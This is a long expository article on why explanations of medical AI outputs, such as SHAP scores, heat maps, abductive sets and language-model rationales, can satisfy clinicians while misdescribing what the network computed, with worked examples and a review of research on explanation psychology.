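# Why explanations that satisfy people may differ from what a neural network computes, and what this means for medical decision support

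## What a neural network computes and what counts as an explanation of it

Medical decision support software takes information about a patient and gives a clinician an output such as a probability, a marked scan or a suggested diagnosis. Much of it now uses neural networks, which are programs that learn from past cases how to turn an input into an output. An output alone is hard to check, so developers often add an explanation. That explanation can satisfy its readers even when it misdescribes what the network did.

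Some products compute risk scores. For example, the network in *Development and validation of deep learning ECG-based prediction of myocardial infarction* takes an electrocardiogram and the patient's age and sex, and gives the probabilities of two types of heart attack and of no heart attack. Image readers find nodules on chest scans, flag bleeding in the brain or read mammograms. Language-model assistants take a description of a case and answer in prose.

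Suppose a clinician reads "diagnosis X because of symptoms A, B and C" in one of these programs. The explanation could be true in any of three senses: the patient has these symptoms, the disease causes them, or the software output X because of them and not because of something else in the record. The clinician can check the first by examining the patient and the second in a textbook, but neither check shows whether the third is true. Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, in *Machine Learning Models Explanations As Interpretations of Evidence*, similarly distinguish explaining a model from explaining the data, or the world that the data describe.

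### From findings to an output

A neural network consists of simple units, and each unit does a small piece of arithmetic. It takes some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results together with a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a function. *Artificial intelligence with deep learning in nuclear medicine and radiology* gives the standard formula:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N + b)

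Here the x's are the inputs, the w's the weights, b the bias and y the unit's output. A common choice for f is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns any negative total into zero and leaves positive totals alone. That small kink makes the unit non-linear, and it has large consequences for anyone who wants to say what a given finding contributed. (A finding, here, is any piece of clinical information in the input: a symptom, a sign, a laboratory value, a region of an image.)

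Suppose a unit has two inputs, fever and neck stiffness, each 1 if present and 0 if absent. Both weights are 1 and the bias is −1. Either sign alone gives a total of 0 and an output of 0. Both together give a total of 1, and the unit becomes active. The effect of fever therefore depends on the rest of the case, because fever changes the output only if the patient also has neck stiffness.

Networks stack such units in layers, so that the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. *A new ensemble heart attack diagnosis (EHAD) model using artificial intelligence techniques* includes a very small network: 13 inputs such as blood pressure, cholesterol, age and sex, then a layer of ten units, a layer of five, and a single output unit for heart disease. If every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, the network has 185 weights and 16 biases. Large language models have billions of such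 numbers. A training procedure sets them by adjusting them a little at a time until the outputs match the recorded results in past cases as closely as it can make them. The internal computation is the whole sequence of numerical operations between input and output. Anyone with the file can print every number in it, but hardly anyone could learn from the printout why a given patient scored high.

A network's output does not show how the network computed it. Rizzo and colleagues point out that a network can reach the same output by quite different routes. A program that tells zebras from salmon may have learned to recognize stripes and gills, or savannas and rivers.

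### One unit, many concepts

A neural network would be easier to understand if each unit stood for one thing. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) calls this a local representation, in which each entity has its own computing element and the layout of the network mirrors the layout of the knowledge. In a distributed representation, a pattern of activity over many units stands for each entity, and each unit takes part in representing many entities. Similar things get similar patterns, so teaching the network that chimpanzees like onions also raises its estimate that gorillas do, without any extra machinery. But the resulting network is harder to understand. Hinton and colleagues warned that even a person who has set every connection by hand may only think they understand the network, because such understanding "can often be illusory" if the network's behavior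 depends on the entire pattern of interacting influences.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied why training might produce units that serve several unrelated concepts, using networks small enough to understand completely. In one experiment, they gave a network five artificial concepts of unequal importance and only two internal dimensions (in effect, two numbers) in which to store them. When the concepts were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important, one per dimension, and dropped the other three. When the researchers made the concepts rarer, so that each was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs, with the concepts in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

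Elhage and colleagues use the term superposition for this storage of more concepts than there are dimensions. It works because the concepts seldom occur together, but it produces false signals, which they call interference. Neighbouring corners of a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so full activity for one concept registers as roughly 31% activity for each neighbour (the cosine of the angle). The non-linear step can filter out small false signals like these as long as few concepts are active at once. Medical data seem well suited to superposition because most patients lack most findings.

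Elhage and colleagues say it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from their toy models, but the observation they set out to explain is better supported. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that most neurons in modern transformers, the type of network behind language models, respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts, although the same layer also contains single-concept neurons. Superposition is the widely accepted reason, but perhaps not the only one. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites work in which noise, or a training penalty that favours sparse activity, also made neurons respond to several concepts. Medical models seem to be affected too. *MedSAE* (2025) assumes superposition in a model of chest X-rays and text, and trains a second network to separate the overlapping concepts.

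A researcher who wants to know whether a network used information about neck stiffness usually can't look up a single unit that represents it. The network may have an internal feature for it, a pattern of activity that someone can link to the concept, but finding that pattern is a research task in itself.

### A program that could print its reasons

Older medical software did not have this problem. MYCIN, a program developed at Stanford in the 1970s to advise on antibiotics for bloodstream infections and meningitis, used rules its builders had obtained from experts. Under Rule 009, if an organism is gram-negative and coccus-shaped, there is "strongly suggestive evidence", with a certainty of 0.8, that it is *Neisseria*. To explain a conclusion, the program printed an English version of the rule it had used to reach it.

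*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how this worked during a consultation. When MYCIN asked a question, the physician could type WHY to see the rule the program was trying to apply, with the conditions already established and those still open. Typing HOW displayed the rules behind an earlier conclusion. In one transcript, a user asks how MYCIN established that the organism was gram-negative, and the program replies "You said so", with the number of the question. MYCIN drew these explanations from a stored record of every goal it had pursued, the rules it had tried for each, whether each rule had succeeded and, if not, which condition had failed. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the feature began as a debugging command, added by Edward Shortliffe, that displayed the current rule in program code. The research group then realised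 that an English version would be useful to physicians.

MYCIN's printout matched the program about as closely as an explanation can, but it explained little of the medicine. This became clear when Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, tried to use the rules to teach students. One rule prevents the program from prescribing tetracycline to a child under eight, but it does not include the reason, which is that the drug settles in developing bone and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN also could not justify the order of its questions, which often depended on the order in which someone had typed in the rules. Clancey reports that physicians, too, very often could not justify rules they believed and followed.

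A neural network has no written rule to print. *Deep Learning for AI*, by Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, contrasts the tradition in which people write rules that operate on symbols with the one in which training produces vectors of activity (lists of numbers) and the connections between them. The nearest equivalent to MYCIN's answer would be a printout of the 201 numbers in the small heart-disease network, which would be complete and accurate, but no cardiologist would want it as an explanation.

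### Explanations made after the fact

Developers therefore add a post-hoc explanation, which accounts for the output using a method other than the computation that produced it. These explanations fall into three main types.

A heat map is an overlay on an image that marks the regions a method rates as important to the output. One popular method, Grad-CAM, works backwards from the predicted label to estimate which regions raised its score. Importance scores are similar but apply to lists of findings, giving each finding a number for its share in the output. LIME calculates these numbers by repeatedly masking parts of the input and fitting a simpler model to the results, while SHAP uses Shapley values, which divide credit by a rule from game theory. The third family, written reasons, comes from language models, which can justify an output in fluent prose. *Enhancing Understanding of Language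 Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) separates free-text explanations from chain-of-thought reasoning, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer. Chain of thought is less clearly an after-the-fact explanation, because the model's earlier text becomes input for what it writes next. The text can therefore affect the answer, although it is only a small part of the computation.

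Products also combine the families of explanation. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (Kamalov, 2026) examines a model that predicts whether a patient with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's dementia within 36 months. A Shapley method assigns each type of test a share of the prediction, and a language model turns the shares into a short report for the clinician. Each step can introduce differences between the explanation and what the model computed.

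### Plausible and faithful

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that researchers kept confusing plausibility with faithfulness, although an explanation can have either one without the other. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process, meaning what determined the output.

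If an image reader marks a lung nodule, and its alarm disappears when someone blanks out the nodule, the explanation is plausible and, on that evidence, faithful. A model can also detect collapsed lungs by spotting the chest drain that doctors insert to treat them. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, lists this among the known shortcuts, which are cues that predict the right label in the training data without being signs of the disease. A heat map centred on the drain would seem absurd to a radiologist, but it would be faithful, and useful because it would expose the fault. A dementia report that cites an amyloid brain scan the patient never had is plausible, because such a scan is a sensible thing to cite, but it is not faithful. A heat map that marks an empty corner of the film when the model responded to the texture of the lung is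 neither plausible nor faithful.

The dementia report is more plausible than it sounds. Kamalov hid up to four expensive types of test from the model and used standard methods to fill the gaps with substitute values, such as the average. Depending on the method, 12% to 23% of the total credit went to tests the model had not been given. One could defend the scores themselves, since the substitute values did enter the calculation. The error comes when a reader, or a language model writing up the scores, mistakes a substitute value for the patient's own result.

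Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind when the stakes are high. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the attached explanation for the model's real reasoning. The radiologists' review reaches a similar view because such an explanation looks exactly like a faithful one on inspection. Jacovi and Goldberg also hold that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

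Better decisions by users do not prove that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers that came with highlighted words, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

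Faithfulness is a matter of degree. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so a critic can always find an input on which it fails. Jacovi and Goldberg think that searching for such counterexamples is unproductive. They call instead for measuring how faithful a method is and whether that is enough to be useful for a given model, task or kind of case. That standard is fairer for medical software too, though someone must still decide how much faithfulness is enough.

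### Is it right, is it sound, is it the model's reason?

A clinician who reads "X because of A, B and C" has to find out whether X is the right diagnosis, whether A, B and C are good medical grounds for it, and whether they led the model to X. These are separate questions, but people can easily mistake a yes to one for a yes to the others.

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), which tested language models on clinical questions, includes a case where a model's plausible explanation only partly matched what drove its answer. The model's stated reasons included congenital dysmorphic features, heart anomalies, an underactive parathyroid and DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder. Unusual facial features are typical of DiGeorge syndrome, so a paediatrician would probably accept the whole list. The heart anomalies, the parathyroid problem and the syndrome itself did drive the answer, but the dysmorphic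 features made no real difference to it.

Conversely, a model may give an accurate explanation of how it reached a wrong diagnosis, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes. Someone looking for errors would want this kind of explanation.

Each question also needs its own kind of evidence. Follow-up and accuracy statistics help show whether the answer is right. Reviewers need only medical knowledge to judge whether the reasons are sound, and they can score this with a checklist. But *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) observes that a checklist can verify only what a model has stated, not why it stated it. Testing whether a reason is the model's own therefore requires intervening on the model. The simplest intervention is ablation, which means removing a finding from the input and checking whether the output changes. The finding mattered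 if the output changes. Otherwise, the model may not have used the finding, or the input may have contained enough other support for the same answer.

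## Formal reasons why a short list of findings can misdescribe a computation

Removing a finding and watching the output can fail as a test of a stated reason, even on a program simple enough to check by hand. A list of the most important findings can also mislead when every number on it is correct. Two invented programs illustrate these problems.

### Many small contributions

Suppose a program estimates the probability of a disease by adding up points for 200 findings. The points are log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds of disease), so a total of 0 corresponds to a probability of one half. This formula turns a total L into a probability p:

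p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

A patient with none of the findings gets the baseline of −4, a probability of about 0.02. Now take a patient who has all 200. Five findings add 0.4 each, and the other 195 add 3.0 together, or about 0.015 each:

−4 + (5 × 0.4) + 3.0 = 1

The probability is 0.73. The program outputs "disease" for anything above one half, so it does so here.

An explanation limited to five reasons would correctly list the five large findings, since each adds about 26 times as much as a small one. But a patient with only those five would have a total of −4 + 2 = −2, a probability of 0.12, and the output would be "no disease". The other 195 findings contributed three of the five points that separate this patient from the baseline. They were not enough alone either, since without the five large findings the total would be −1 and the probability 0.27.

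The scoring method works correctly here. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, note that SHAP recovers each input's contribution, measured against its average, when a model adds up separate contributions, as this one does. The problem comes from cutting the list off at five and from reading "because of these five" to mean that the five were enough. Adding the line "195 other findings: +3.0" would correct that impression and show the clinician that most of the case for the disease lies in findings too numerous to read one by one.

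### More evidence than the answer needs

The other program uses three symptoms, A, B and C. It outputs 1 ("disease") if the patient has at least two of them and 0 otherwise. This patient has all three.

Ablation can score a symptom by how much removing it changes the output. Removing A leaves the patient with B and C, so the output stays at 1. Removing only B or only C doesn't change the output either, so all three symptoms score 0. Yet the output depends on them, since a patient with no symptoms gets 0. The scores are 0 because the output is overdetermined, meaning that the patient has more evidence than the program needs.

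Removing symptoms two at a time solves the problem here, because any patient left with one symptom gets 0. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) state more generally in *FAME* that two features can be "individually irrelevant yet jointly critical", so it is a mistake to discard several at once because each seemed irrelevant when tested alone. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Twenty findings form 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and more than a million groups of all sizes.

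Real cases are often overdetermined, since a typical presentation of a disease includes several signs that support the same diagnosis. In the DiGeorge case, for instance, the heart anomalies and the name of the syndrome may have been enough to produce the language model's answer, which would hide any effect of the dysmorphic features.

Shapley values handle the three-symptom case better because they take every combination into account. For a set N of n findings, the Shapley value of finding i is

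φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every group S of findings that leaves out i, |S| is the number of findings in the group, and v(S) is the output when the patient has only the findings in S. The second bracket is the amount that i adds to the group. The first is a weight, which for three findings is 1/3 for the empty group, 1/6 for each group of one and 1/3 for the group of two. For symptom A, the sum looks like this:

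| Other symptoms present | Output without A | Output with A | Added by A | Weight | Weight × added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| B and C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 1/3. B and C have the same role in the program as A, so they also get 1/3, and the three scores add up to the full output of 1. A's score can also be found by adding the symptoms one at a time. The second symptom added always changes the output from 0 to 1, and A is second in two of the six possible orders.

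One can also look for a group of symptoms that is enough by itself. Any two are enough: A and B, A and C, or B and C.

A developer could therefore truthfully report that no single symptom made a difference, that each gets a third of the credit, or that A and B were enough. These statements don't conflict because they are answers to different questions. A clinician who suspects that A was recorded by mistake needs the ablation result, which shows that the output would be the same without A. A clinician who has confirmed A and B and is deciding whether to check for C needs to know that A and B are enough. Equal shares of credit are less obviously useful to a clinician, although they correct the impression that none of the symptoms counted.

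### How the choice of comparison changes the credit

The table above compares the patient with someone who has no symptoms, but other comparisons are possible. Suppose each symptom occurs independently in half of all patients, and v(S) is the average output when the symptoms in S are present and the others vary as they do in that population. The expected output is then 1/2 if nothing is known about the patient, 3/4 if one symptom is known to be present, and 1 if two are. The Shapley value of each symptom falls from 1/3 to 1/6, even though the program and the patient are the same.

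Shapley values are the only scores with certain desirable properties, as defenders of SHAP often point out, but they are unique only after someone has chosen v, and that choice has its own consequences (*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, 2026). Exact Shapley values can also be impractical to compute, because they average over all 2^p groups of p features (*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, 2026). The program with 200 findings would have about 10^60 groups, so software has to estimate the values from a sample unless the model has a convenient structure.

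Even exact SHAP scores can mislead. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a small model with two yes-or-no inputs. If input 1 is present, the output is 1 regardless of input 2. Otherwise, the output is 3/2 with input 2 and −1/2 without it. When both inputs are present, input 1 alone guarantees the output, but SHAP gives input 1 a score of 0 and input 2 a score of 1/4.

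This happens because two effects cancel out. The average output over all four combinations is 3/4. Learning that input 1 is present raises the expected output by 1/4, to 1. But someone who already knows that input 2 is present expects 5/4, so learning that input 1 is also present lowers the expected output by 1/4. The score averages these two changes, which gives 0. The score is arguably an accurate account of how the expected output changes, but most readers would wrongly take a score of 0 to mean that the model did not use the input.

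Létoffé and colleagues propose a different v, equal to 1 if a group of inputs guarantees the output and 0 if it does not. This gives input 1 all the credit, and in the three-symptom program it again gives each symptom 1/3. They compared the resulting rankings with SHAP's on 11 datasets, scoring the overlap among the top five features from 0 to 1. Average overlap was about 0 for images of handwritten digits, about 0.2 for heart-scan measurements and 0.84 for a small dataset about iris flowers. Their conclusion that there is essentially no correlation is too strong, given the iris result, but the results do show that two defensible definitions of importance can produce very different lists.

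Methods for dividing credit among inputs also disagree on straightforward cases. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) consider a function that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of 0 for both. Their method, integrated gradients, moves in a straight line from the baseline to the inputs and adds up each input's effect along the way. It assigns the entire output to the input of 1, because that input is the smaller number throughout. The Shapley method gives each input half, because the output stays at 0 until both have risen. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result to the other.

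### Different computations with the same outputs

All the methods so far treat a program as a function, a rule that assigns an output to each input. But different computations can produce the same function. For example, two small neural networks of the ReLU units described earlier can both carry out the "at least two of three" rule. Each symptom has the value 1 if present and 0 if absent.

The counting network adds up the symptoms, s = A + B + C, and computes

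output = ReLU(s − 1) − ReLU(s − 2)

The pair network never counts the symptoms. It has one unit for each pair: ReLU(A + B − 1), ReLU(A + C − 1) and ReLU(B + C − 1). Each unit becomes active only if both of its symptoms are present, like the unit for fever and neck stiffness. The network adds the three results to get p and computes

output = ReLU(p) − ReLU(p − 1)

which is 1 if at least one pair is present.

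For the patient with all three symptoms, s is 3 and the counting network outputs 2 − 1 = 1. In the pair network, all three pair units are active, so p is 3 and the output is 3 − 2 = 1. With two symptoms, one pair unit is active and both networks output 1 − 0 = 1. With one symptom or none, both output 0, so the two networks agree on all eight possible patients.

Varying the symptoms and recording the output cannot show which of these networks is running. Ablation scores, Shapley values and sufficient pairs are identical for both because they depend only on outputs. Telling the networks apart requires access to their internals. The pair network has a unit for A and B that the counting network lacks, and deleting it would make the pair network miss patients who have only those two symptoms.

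Sundararajan and colleagues consider this insensitivity desirable. Their principle of implementation invariance requires a method to give identical scores for any two networks whose outputs match on every input. They reason that training can produce different weights for the same function, depending on where it starts, and that the credit a finding receives should not depend on the starting point. They criticize DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation for violating this principle. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) makes a similar argument, that scores violating the principle may reflect "unimportant aspects of model structure" instead of the model's decisions.

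Those aspects don't matter to a clinician who asks what the software would output if a symptom were absent, but they matter a great deal if a vendor claims that the software "recognises the combination of A and B, as a specialist would". That claim would be true of the pair network and false of the counting network. Importance scores can accurately identify which findings determined an output without describing how the network computed it.

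### What the impossibility theorems prove

Readers often use importance scores to predict how the model would respond if a finding were slightly different, which is a more modest aim than describing the computation. For example, a reader who sees a large positive score for a high potassium level may assume that a slightly lower level would reduce the predicted risk.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large class of scores cannot support this inference in general. The result applies to any method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between this patient's output and the average output for a reference group. Linearity concerns models that are a sum of separate functions, one per finding, and requires that each finding get the score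 it would get from its own function alone.

The problem occurs even in a model with a single input. Suppose a model predicts risk from potassium alone, the average prediction for the reference group is 0.2, and this patient's prediction is 0.6. Completeness requires potassium's score to be 0.4. Now suppose a second model has the same average and the same prediction for this patient, but its risk curve slopes down at the patient's potassium level, where the first model's curve slopes up. Potassium's score is still 0.4, so a clinician can't tell from the score whether a slightly lower level would reduce or increase the predicted risk.

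One can always build such a pair if two assumptions hold. First, the finding must be able to vary in a range around the patient's value, and the reference group must include some values outside the small neighbourhood that the user is asking about. Second, the type of model must be flexible enough to behave in any chosen way near the patient and to bend in straight-line segments elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet the second condition. The proof keeps the model unchanged near the patient and bends it further away, where members of the reference group lie, until the score reaches any chosen value.

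Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms familiar from medical testing. Treat the scores as a diagnostic test for some behaviour of the model, such as rising as opposed to falling. Sensitivity is then the chance of detecting the behaviour in a model that has it, and specificity is the chance of correctly clearing a model that does not. For any rule that relies on the scores alone,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

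A coin toss does as well. Both quantities refer to the worst case among these models, so the theorem is about what the scores can guarantee, not how often they will mislead in practice.

The same paper also examines how often this mismatch occurs. In one very simple family of curves, the sign of the score disagreed with the direction of the model's response at least a quarter of the time. The researchers also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images, and tested whether the scores could show which direction of change in a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, a smoothed version of them and LIME did much better on some of the tables but were also about as good as chance on images.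 None of the eight datasets was a set of patient records, so the experiments don't provide an error rate for medical software.

The theorems still allow several ways to learn how a model behaves. If the model is linear, most methods recover its behaviour exactly. A gradient, which measures the slope of the output at the patient's own values, is reliable for sufficiently small changes. Anyone who can run the model can also test a change directly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect whether a 5% change in ten features can move the output by more than 1%, with perfect specificity and over 90% sensitivity. This calculation assumes a known limit on how fast the output can change. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features, but for a single potassium value, a clinician would usually learn more from a handful of runs than from the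 score.

Later work finds similar limits in other methods, but it also identifies conditions under which explanations help. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions that the user could not have ruled out from the output alone. SHAP fails even this weak test for decision trees of unlimited depth, because a deep enough tree can match any finite set of predictions and still produce the same scores. It passes if the user knows that the tree's depth is limited. Gradients are informative for a perfectly straight line, but not for a nearly straight one with tiny wiggles. A score is therefore more informative when it comes with evidence that the model is simple or stable.

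When findings are correlated, their ranking can also change after a model is retrained. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when findings are collinear, meaning they carry much the same information, no method can rank them all in a way that is both faithful to each model and stable across equally good models. For example, two blood tests for kidney function might swap places on the list after an update, even if the software performs exactly as before.

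### Short lists with a guarantee

A short explanation can still be true. For example, "A and B were enough" is true of the three-symptom program. Some researchers have built a method around statements of this kind, which they call abductive explanations.

An abductive explanation is a set S of findings that meets two conditions. First, every possible input that agrees with this patient on S gets the same output:

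for every input x′, if x′ agrees with x on S, then f(x′) = f(x)

Second, the set is minimal, meaning that dropping any finding from it would break the guarantee. A reader can draw definite conclusions about a very large number of other inputs from such a list, but not from an importance score.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, showed how to compute these sets for neural networks. They translate the network into equations and inequalities, with a yes-or-no variable for whether each ReLU unit is on. A solver then looks for an input that has the chosen findings but produces a different output. If it proves that no such input exists, the findings are sufficient.

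To make the set minimal, the procedure starts with the whole case and checks whether it can release each finding in turn. In the three-symptom program, it can release A because B and C guarantee the output whatever A is. It can't then release B as well, because a patient with only C would get 0. C stays for the same reason, which leaves B and C. Unlike simple ablation, the procedure keeps A free while testing the others, which exposes the overlap between the findings.

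The guarantee is valuable because sets found without it are often not sufficient. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) compared their provable sets with those from methods that rely on sampling or rules of thumb, and the latter were not sufficient in most cases. A nearly sufficient explanation can also be much less informative than a sufficient one. Günther and colleagues study anchors, which are rules such as "if these values lie in these ranges, the output is usually the same". When trees can have unlimited depth, an anchor is informative if it holds without exception, but not if it has any exceptions.

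However, a guaranteed list can be long. Ignatiev and colleagues tested small networks on tables with 9 to 32 features, and the minimal sets contained 60.5% of the features on average. In a heart-disease dataset with 13 features, the average set contained about eight, but some patients' sets contained only three and others contained all 13. In a hepatitis dataset with 19 features, the sets ranged from six features to all 19.

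The problem is worse for the program with 200 findings. If its 195 small findings are equal in size, the shortest list that guarantees "disease" contains the five large findings and 131 small ones, 136 in total. Even that list would guarantee only the label. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) points out that abductive explanations do not describe the model's confidence across the cases they cover. A patient with only those 136 findings would have a probability of 0.504, just above the threshold, compared with 0.73 for the patient whose output the list explains.

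The method takes so much computation that researchers have applied it only to fairly small networks. Checking whether a single set is sufficient is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large case, and Bassan and colleagues note that the usual search needs one check per input. They save time by merging units that behave alike to make a smaller network. Any set sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. Boumazouza and colleagues use approximate bounds to release many pixels from the set at once, and in 2026 they produced the first explanations of their kind for a ResNet, a common type of image network, on small everyday photographs. Both groups weaken the guarantee to make this feasible. It holds only while the pixels outside the set stay within a fixed distance of their original values, so it does not cover an image in which those pixels look completely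 different.

The same output can also have several minimal sets, and they can differ in length. In the 200-finding program, a search that released two of the large findings early would end with 186 entries instead of 136. When Ignatiev and colleagues explained images of handwritten digits, they released pixels from the top left to the bottom right, and the explanation consisted mostly of the lower part of the picture. They acknowledge that this "may not satisfy some users". Releasing pixels in a different order gave more sensible-looking explanations, and they recommend trying various orders because one case can have "myriads" of correct explanations.

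This advice is harmless if the reader knows about the alternatives. Otherwise, following it means choosing among true statements by how plausible they look. A developer could show a cardiologist the one sufficient set that resembles textbook reasoning and leave out others that include, for example, the hospital that performed the scan. The explanation would be correct, but the cardiologist would be wrong to conclude from it that the model reasons like a cardiologist.

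Sonna and Grastien (2026), in *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning*, face this problem when comparing abductive explanations with the combinations of symptoms that clinicians consider sufficient for a diagnosis. Their strict test counts a diagnosis as aligned with clinical reasoning only if every minimal set contains the clinicians' combination, while their relaxed test requires only one to contain it. If clinicians rely on A and B, the three-symptom program passes the relaxed test but fails the strict one, because A and C also form a minimal set, as do B and C. The strict test is safer for detecting shortcuts, but it requires searching all the minimal sets.

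*From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) therefore claims too much when it says that minimality identifies the inputs a model "actually relies on". A and B form a minimal set, but the program treats C exactly as it treats A and B. The guarantee also doesn't show how the model works. "A and B were enough" is true of both the pair network, which has a unit for A and B, and the counting network, which has no such unit.

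## Experiments on what people accept as an explanation

A single output can have several true explanations, as in the three-symptom program, so whoever writes the explanation has to choose among them. Psychologists have studied which explanations satisfy people. Most of their experiments concern everyday events and human choices, but the results help explain why a short list of symptoms can seem complete to a reader who has seen almost nothing of the computation.

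### Why this disease and not another

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) brings together research on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. One of its main findings is that people ask contrastive questions, meaning they want to know why one thing happened instead of another (the "foil"). Suppose a program outputs "pneumonia" for a breathless patient when the doctor expected heart failure. Breathlessness may have added a lot to the pneumonia score, but citing it wouldn't answer the doctor's question, because it would have supported heart failure too. A high fever would be a better answer because it favors pneumonia over heart failure.

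Importance scores usually compare the patient with a symptom-free or average patient, not with one who has another disease, such as heart failure. Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, see this as a basic mismatch. Doctors look for the diagnosis that best explains the signs by weighing it against others, whereas most AI systems go from data to a label without explicitly comparing the alternatives. A ranking of findings wouldn't tell a patient why her neighbour had the same symptoms but got a different diagnosis.

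Ploug and Holm overstate their case when they describe most current methods as explaining only the system in general, since LIME and SHAP both produce scores for individual patients. A developer could also calculate scores for the difference between two diagnoses, which would come closer to answering the doctor's question.

People do not always prefer contrastive explanations. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) compared contrastive with full explanations of software agents' decisions in six scenarios. Participants significantly preferred the contrastive version in some scenarios and the full version in others. Their ratings of explanation quality did not differ significantly between the two types in any scenario.

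Miller also found that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event. They pick one or two causes from a very large number, and cognitive biases influence the choice. Giving only one or two causes is often sensible. Ploug and Holm give the example of a patient who asks why he has lung cancer and hears that it is probably because of 60 pack-years of smoking. That is a good answer, even though a biologist could also describe the mutations in his lung cells.

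People also find causes more satisfying than statistics. According to Miller, a statistical generalisation is a poor explanation of why something happened unless the generalisation is itself given a causal explanation. "Patients with results like these often had the disease" may be a fair summary of what a risk model learned, but a reader will probably prefer an account of how the disease produces the results, which may be medically sound yet play no part in the model's computation.

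Finally, people fit explanations to what they think the listener knows and wants. In another of Ploug and Holm's examples, a patient asks why her ultrasound scan used a contrast agent, and the clinician explains how the agent reflects sound. The answer is correct, but she may have wanted to know whether the doctors suspected cancer.

### One disease or two

Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, tested whether people prefer explanations with fewer causes. She used invented diseases to limit the influence of prior knowledge. Participants read about Treda, an alien with sore "minttels" and purple spots. One disease always caused both symptoms, a second caused only the soreness, and a third caused only the spots. Lombrozo then asked participants for the most satisfying explanation of the symptoms. When they had no information about how common the diseases were,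 96% chose the one disease that caused both.

That choice may have been reasonable, because having two diseases is usually less likely than having one. In a second experiment, Lombrozo therefore told 144 students how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. In the most extreme version, 50 had the disease that caused both symptoms, while 610 and 620 had the other two. If the diseases are independent, the probability of having the single disease is 50/750, or about 0.07, and the probability of having both of the others is (610/750) × (620/750), or about 0.67, about ten times as high. Even so, 39% of participants in this group chose the single disease.

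A third experiment replaced the written totals with pictures of individual aliens who tested positive or negative. The results were similar, except when the odds were nearly even:

| Odds of one disease against two | Chose one disease (written totals) | Chose one disease (individual cases) |
|---|---|---|
| 15:1 | 94% | 96% |
| 9:10 | 89% | 59% |
| 1:2 | 67% | 56% |
| 1:10 | 39% | 41% |

Participants did respond to the probabilities, since fewer chose the single disease as it became less likely. Lombrozo calculates that in the experiment with written totals they behaved as if the simpler explanation started with odds of about four to one in its favour. Poor arithmetic doesn't seem to explain this preference. Most participants could work out a joint probability when asked, and those who could were not significantly more likely to choose the two diseases.

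The choice may also have affected what people remembered. About 7% of the aliens had the single disease. When the odds were 1:2 against it, participants who chose it anyway estimated on average that 19% of aliens had it, but they did not overestimate the other diseases in the same way. Those who chose two diseases estimated 8%. Lombrozo argues that accepting the explanation inflated the estimate, rather than a high estimate leading people to accept the explanation, because the error appeared only where the simple explanation was unlikely. However, the experiment did not assign people to an explanation, so it can't establish which caused the other.

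In a fourth experiment, Lombrozo also told participants how many aliens had each pair of diseases. Only 17% then chose the single disease, compared with 61% at the same odds without that information. Asking for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one had a much smaller effect, with 46% still choosing the single disease.

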